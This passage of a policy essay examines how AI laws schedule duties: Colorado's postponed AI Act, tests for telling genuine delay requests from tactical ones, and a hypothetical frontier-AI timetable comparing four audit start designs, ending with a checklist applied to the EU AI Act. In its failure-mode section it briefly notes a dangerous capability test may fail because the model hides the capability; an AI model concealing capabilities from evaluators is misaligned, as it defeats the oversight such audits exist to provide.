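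The new law requires companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them, and lets people ask for a human to reconsider an unfavourable one. It drops the original law's duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments, as IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* explains. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first law was "pretty aggressive".

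Business groups then asked for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the duties should start at least 12 months after the attorney general's final rules. The attorney general had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". That promise gives a careful company weak protection, since a later attorney general could drop it.

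The January date still stood on 20 November, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Enforcement will probably start later because the developer xAI is suing over the law. LawFuel reports that, under a court-approved stay, the state can't enforce either version until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has up to 28 days after the final rules to file that request.

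In Colorado, a postponement gave opponents time to weaken the duty itself, as happened with US rules on bank capital and on nitrogen oxides from cars. The replacement may be better designed, but a legislator who votes for "six more months" should expect another vote on whether to keep the duty at all.

### Telling a sound request from a tactical one

Four questions help to separate the two.

1. Is the obstacle specific? "The testing standard is missing" is something a regulator can check, while "the rules are too complex" is not.
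2. Is it outside the applicant's control? A company can't publish a government's guidance, but it can hire staff.
3. Do rivals face it too? If a similar company already complies, the applicant may have prepared badly.
4. Will the applicant accept interim protection? A company that only needs time should be willing to do the parts it can already do.

The table applies them to four requests. The answers are judgments.

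| Request | Specific? | Outside the applicant's control? | Shared by rivals? | Interim protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US carmakers, 1972–73 | Yes: converters unproven in mass production | Partly | Mostly, though Honda's prototypes passed | Yes: interim limits |
| EU banks, market risk, 2024–26 | Yes: no US rules | Yes | Not by banks in Canada or Japan | Partly: older capital rules and reporting |
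| AI Act letter, high-risk duties, 2025 | Yes: missing standards | Mostly, though companies help to write them | Yes | Little |
| US Chamber in Colorado, 2026 | Yes: final rules may arrive just before the duties start | Yes | Yes | Partly: it would accept staged dates |

All four requests cited a real obstacle, so a regulator who asked only the first question would have approved them all. That question is more useful for deciding how large the delay should be. The Chamber has a good case for more time on duties whose details depend on the final rules, but a weaker one for delaying the whole law, since a company can already tell applicants that software will help to judge them. The Chamber also asked the attorney general to narrow several duties, which isn't necessary to give companies more time to prepare.

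The answer to the third question can make a deadline look more or less achievable than it is. Honda's success didn't show that General Motors could convert its whole range by 1975. And if every company is unready, they may all have put off preparing because they expected a postponement. Regulators can check by asking for dated evidence of preparation, such as budgets, contracts and test results. They can also compare a company's request for delay with what it has told investors about its readiness.

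### Making delay less profitable

A law can offer relief from a deadline to one company at a time and require the applicant to prove its case, so that one unprepared company doesn't delay the deadline for everyone else. The 1970 Clean Air Act took this approach, but it worked badly because EPA could not credibly threaten to shut down General Motors. A regulator could more credibly refuse relief to an AI developer, because the developer could usually keep selling its older models while it finished testing a new one. A refusal would cost it some sales without closing the business.

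Granting relief to employers one by one is impractical when thousands of them use the same kind of hiring software. A regulator could instead give relief to everyone who faces the same obstacle, such as a missing standard, and end it for all of them a fixed time after the obstacle disappears.

Extensions should also be short, and a company should get only one. For a frontier testing duty, a developer might get 90 days if it applies at least 60 days before the start date. If the regulator doesn't reply, the original date should stand, so that companies can't gain by flooding the regulator with applications. The law should close other routes to the same relief, which the EU failed to do for market risk. These limits don't bind the legislature, as the repeated changes to the US car limits show, but they do force companies that want more time to seek a new law in public.

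When the Bank of England moved the start of its Basel package from July 2025 to January 2027, it kept the date for full implementation at January 2030, which shortened the transition from four and a half years to three. An AI law that requires partial audits at first and full audits later could likewise keep the date for full audits even if the partial ones start late.

Interim duties have the strongest evidence. The temporary car limits put catalytic converters on most new American cars in 1975, while companies were still fighting over the final targets. Colorado had no interim duty, so its residents got none of the 2024 law's protection during two years of negotiation. The interim testing duty suggested for when standards are late would also suit a frontier developer that needs more time to arrange outside tests, as long as the developer limits the model to approved customers in the meantime.

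Companies that comply early should gain from it, or at least not lose. A regulator can charge a company for extra time so that rivals that have already prepared aren't at a disadvantage. If delay saves a developer €2 million a month, a monthly fee of the same amount removes the profit without forcing it to stop. The fee would be unfair when the government caused the delay, so a developer waiting for an official standard should pay nothing.

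US truck engines show how this can work. Most manufacturers met a strict 2010 limit on nitrogen oxides with a treatment system that uses urea. Navistar chose another method, fell short and relied on saved emissions credits. When those ran low in 2012, EPA let it keep selling engines for a penalty of up to $1,919 per engine. Competitors that had already complied thought this was too lenient and sued. A federal court struck the rule down that June because EPA had skipped public comment, and within weeks Navistar said it would adopt its rivals' technology.

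Those competitors had the money and the motive to defend a deadline, and so did the CFC producers that asked for an earlier one. People protected by a safety duty rarely have either. A drafter can create such defenders by getting some companies to comply well before the final date, for example by making early compliance a condition of selling AI to the government. Large companies may then resist even justified relief for smaller rivals, so the regulator still has to judge each request on its evidence.

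## A worked timetable tested against early, middle and late arrival

A timetable that looks sensible can fail if a dangerous capability arrives sooner than its drafters expected. Drafters can look for such weaknesses by writing out the whole timetable and checking what would happen under several arrival dates. The law below is hypothetical, and its numbers illustrate how different designs behave rather than predict when any capability will arrive.

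### A model timetable

The law covers developers of the most capable models, and months count from the day it passes.

| Month | What starts | What can move the date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whistleblower protection; the regulator begins hiring and starts work on audit standards | Nothing |
| 3 | Registration and incident reporting, with fines for lying or failing to report | Nothing |
| 6 | Published safety frameworks; basic model security; developers test new models for dangerous capabilities before release and let the regulator repeat the tests | Nothing |
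| 6, then every 6 months | An independent panel reviews the timetable | A serious incident or a jump in test scores brings the review forward |
| 12 | Trial audits of developers that volunteer | Nothing |
| 18 | Strong model security | Starts earlier if a model reaches the capability threshold |
| 36 at the latest | Outside audit before release | Starts 5 months after a model reaches the capability threshold, if that is sooner |
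| 36 to 48 | The regulator's permission before release, for models that two different kinds of test flag | Waits for reliable tests, but only until month 48 |

The duties in the early rows cost little and give the regulator information it will need for the later ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 similarly, as a law that collects evidence from companies to inform later policy and lets government check that evidence.

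Illinois has enacted a timetable of this kind. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that has 90 days to comply. Whistleblower duties also start in 2027, but the duty to publish a safety framework does not start until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That extra year is hard to justify because Illinois defines large frontier developers by the same computation and revenue figures as California, which has required them to publish frameworks since January 2026.

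The Illinois audit checks once a year whether a developer has complied with the law, so a company could release a dangerous model months before an auditor looks at its work. The worked timetable requires the audit before release. This protects people better, but a slow audit delays the product.

### Four ways to schedule the audit

Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in month 9, month 24 or month 60. The drafter is choosing between four start dates for the audit duty:

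- **A, late date.** Audits start in month 36, whatever happens.
- **B, petition.** The date is still month 36, but anyone can ask the regulator to bring it forward. The process takes 18 months from the capability's arrival, the time that the US ozone law allows for a petition and a rule.
- **C, trigger.** Audits start five months after the capability arrives. Outside testers take two months to confirm the test score, and companies then get three months' notice. Month 36 is the long-stop date.
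- **D, early date.** Audits start in month 12, whatever happens.

The model timetable uses the trigger. The next table counts uncovered months and "early" months, in which the duty applies before the capability exists.

| Design | Arrival in month 9 | Arrival in month 24 | Arrival in month 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: late date | 36 − 9 = 27 uncovered | 36 − 24 = 12 uncovered | 60 − 36 = 24 early |
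| B: petition | 27 − 9 = 18 uncovered | 36 − 24 = 12 uncovered | 60 − 36 = 24 early |
| C: trigger | 14 − 9 = 5 uncovered | 29 − 24 = 5 uncovered | 60 − 36 = 24 early |
| D: early date | 12 − 9 = 3 uncovered | 24 − 12 = 12 early | 60 − 12 = 48 early |

The petition makes no difference if the capability arrives in month 24, because the new rule would come in month 42, six months after the duty starts anyway. The example also favors the petition by assuming that someone files it on the day the capability arrives. The petition's main weakness is how long the procedure takes. A six-month procedure, like the one suggested earlier for AI laws, would leave six uncovered months in both the early and middle cases, almost as few as the trigger leaves.

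The trigger could do better too, with a threshold set five months' worth of progress below the danger level.

### Weighing late months against early ones

To compare the designs, a drafter has to decide how bad an uncovered month is relative to an early one. The next table treats the three arrival dates as equally likely and measures each design's loss in early months. For example, if an uncovered month is nine times as bad as an early one, the early date has an average loss of (3 × 9 + 12 + 48) / 3 = 29.

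| Design | Average cost if an uncovered month is as bad as an early one | Average cost if it is nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| A: late date | 21.0 | 125 |
| B: petition | 18.0 | 98 |
| C: trigger | **11.3** | 38 |
| D: early date | 21.0 | **29** |

The trigger is best when the two kinds of month are equally bad, and the early date is best when uncovered months are nine times as bad. This fits the k/(k + h) rule, which favours earlier dates as lateness becomes more costly. If *r* is the ratio of late to early cost, the two designs are equal when

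10r + 24 = 3r + 60,

which gives a ratio of about 5.1. The trigger beats the late date and the petition at any ratio, since it has the same number of early months as they do and fewer uncovered ones.

The probability of each arrival date also matters. If month 60 has a 60% chance and the other two dates have 20% each, the early date is better than the trigger only when an uncovered month is more than 12 times as bad as an early one. Two people who agree about the harm can therefore prefer different designs if their forecasts differ.

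Testing three arrival dates is enough to expose a design's weaknesses but not to choose an exact start month. At nine to one, starting audits in month 9 would score better than starting them in month 12, but only because the example happens to put the early arrival in month 9.

Counting months also assumes that each one matters equally. Gan gives a counterexample. In one version of the model, with a risk ceiling about three times looser than in the main scenario, a year-long pause for safety research keeps both promises only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, too much of what the company learns goes out of date, and if it starts later, the company has already broken the ceiling, which no later pause can undo. For a danger like this, even the early date's three uncovered months could be too many.

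### Four ways the designs can fail

The comparison so far assumes that everything works. The next table shows how many months are uncovered when something goes wrong. The first figure in each cell is for arrival in month 9, and the second is for arrival in month 24.

| What goes wrong | A: late date | B: petition | C: trigger | D: early date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 / 12 | 18 / 12 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 0 |
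| The test misses the capability | 27 / 12 | 18 / 12 | 27 / 12 | 3 / 0 |
| The legislature postpones the fixed date by 16 months | 43 / 28 | 18 / 18 | 5 / 5 | 19 / 4 |
| There are no competent auditors until month 18 | 27 / 12 | 18 / 12 | 9 / 5 | 9 / 0 |
| Companies release early, and those models stay exempt for 12 months | 39 / 24 | 30 / 24 | 17 / 17 | 15 / 0 |

**The test might miss the capability** because the model hides it or because nobody thought to test for it. The trigger then does nothing, and audits start on the long-stop date, as in the late-date design. If the test misses one dangerous capability in five, the early date becomes better than the trigger at a ratio of about 2.8, instead of 5.1.

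A petition is a useful backup because users or company staff may notice what the test missed. If someone notices three months after the capability arrives and the procedure takes six months, the duty starts nine months after arrival. For a capability that arrives in month 9, that is much better than waiting 27 months.

The test can also raise a false alarm. If it flags a harmless model in month 10 and the real danger arrives in month 60, audits start in month 15 and run for 45 months before anyone needs them, compared with 24 months without the false alarm.

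None of the four designs helps if the law doesn't cover the developer. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will keep their training runs just below California's computation threshold, or organise their business to stay under its revenue threshold.

**The legislature postpones the duty.** The EU postponed its main high-risk duties by 16 months. A delay that long hurts the early-date design most, increasing its uncovered months from three to 19 if the capability arrives in month 9. The trigger is unaffected as long as legislators move only the long-stop date. At nine to one, the early date is normally better than the trigger, but a one-in-six chance of postponement is enough to reverse that.

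That may overstate the risk. If a dangerous model appeared in month 9, legislators would probably be less willing to postpone a duty due in month 12. But the EU did postpone duties for systems that people were already using. And if the capability doesn't arrive until month 60, postponement is a good decision because it avoids 16 months of unneeded audits.

**There are no competent auditors.** Illinois allowed roughly a year and a half to build up auditing expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Suppose the hypothetical law's auditors also need 18 months. The early date would then require audits for six months before anyone could do them properly. If the capability arrived in month 9, the trigger would require them four months too soon. In either case, the regulator would have to stop all new releases or accept worthless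 audits. The table assumes it accepts them, so both designs leave nine months uncovered.

Eighteen months may not be enough. The Illinois General Assembly requires auditors to show that they have worked with experts in frontier model safety. It also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules are sensible, but they shrink an already small pool of firms.

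Other states are still working out who should count as an auditor. Governor Newsom signed two California laws on this in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on how it will select and regulate organisations that check AI systems, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explains. The other requires a public register of auditors by January 2029, a year after Illinois's audits begin, and bans unregistered firms from offering audits. Virginia has only asked a commission to recommend a licensing law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

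The model timetable reduces this risk by starting work on standards in month 0 and trial audits in month 12. The tests that developers must run from month 6 would also provide some protection while auditors learn the job.

**Companies release early to gain an exemption.** A duty to get an audit "before release" exempts every model already on the market, even if the drafter didn't intend it to. A developer with a dangerous model therefore has a reason to release it before the duty starts. If it then sells the model for another 12 months, the uncovered period grows by 12 months. The trigger is especially easy to exploit because companies get three months' notice of exactly when the duty will start. With the early date, a company can do this only if the capability arrives before month 12.

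The law can deal with this by requiring an audit, within six months, of any older model that the developer still offers. A developer that plans to let anyone download a model should have to hold it back from the day a test first flags it.

### Changing the draft

The trigger does worst when the test fails, and the early date does worst when legislators postpone it. A drafter who can't rule out either problem could keep the trigger but move the long-stop date from month 36 to month 24, and add the six-month petition as a backup.

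If everything works, the revised design leaves five uncovered months for an arrival in month 9, none for month 24, and 60 − 24 = 36 early months for month 60. The average weighted total is 13.7 when uncovered and early months are equally bad, and 27 when uncovered months are nine times as bad. This is close to the best of the original four designs at the first ratio and slightly better than all of them at the second. These results slightly overstate the design's performance because the middle arrival falls exactly on the long-stop date. An arrival in month 20 would leave four uncovered months. If the test misses the capability and nobody petitions, the worst case is 24 − 9 = 15 uncovered months, down from 27.

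The change adds another year of unneeded audits if the capability arrives late. Someone who thinks audits hold back useful products, or that late arrival is by far the most likely, could reasonably keep month 36.

### A checklist for judging a timetable

These questions work for any proposed AI timetable. The right-hand column applies them to the EU AI Act after its 2026 amendment.

| Question | The AI Act as amended |
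|---|---|
| Do the dates reflect when harm is likely, as well as when companies will be ready? | Partly. Legislators cited the rapid advance of general-purpose models, but set the new high-risk dates mainly by readiness. |
| Do cheap reporting duties start first, with fines for lying? | Partly. Duties for general-purpose models started a year before fines. |
| What happens if standards are late? | The high-risk duties start anyway, but nothing happens to whoever is late. |
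| Can a duty start sooner if the danger does? | For a single general-purpose model, yes. The Act's application dates can't move without a new law. |
| Is the trigger hard to game, and does it have a backup? | Mostly. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the computation threshold. |
| Can a review tighten the rules, and does anything happen if it is late? | It can lead to tighter rules, but a late review has no automatic consequence. |
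| Do exemptions for existing AI end? | For general-purpose models, in August 2027. For most private high-risk systems, only when the design changes significantly. |
| If legislators postpone a duty, does anything protect people in the meantime? | Other laws do, but the amendment added no interim version of the high-risk duties. |

The Act does better on general-purpose models than on high-risk systems, partly because its scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a risky model (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). The duties for general-purpose models started 12 months after the Act entered into force, as in the early-date design. A capability that arrived in month 9 would have gone uncovered for three months, and developers would not have risked a fine until 15 months after it arrived.

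High-risk AI was already in use when the Act entered into force, so its uncovered period began that day. The period will last 40 months for sensitive uses such as hiring, 48 months for AI in regulated products, and longer for any system that keeps its exemption. An amendment setting an end date for the exemption would shorten those systems' uncovered period without moving the start dates again.
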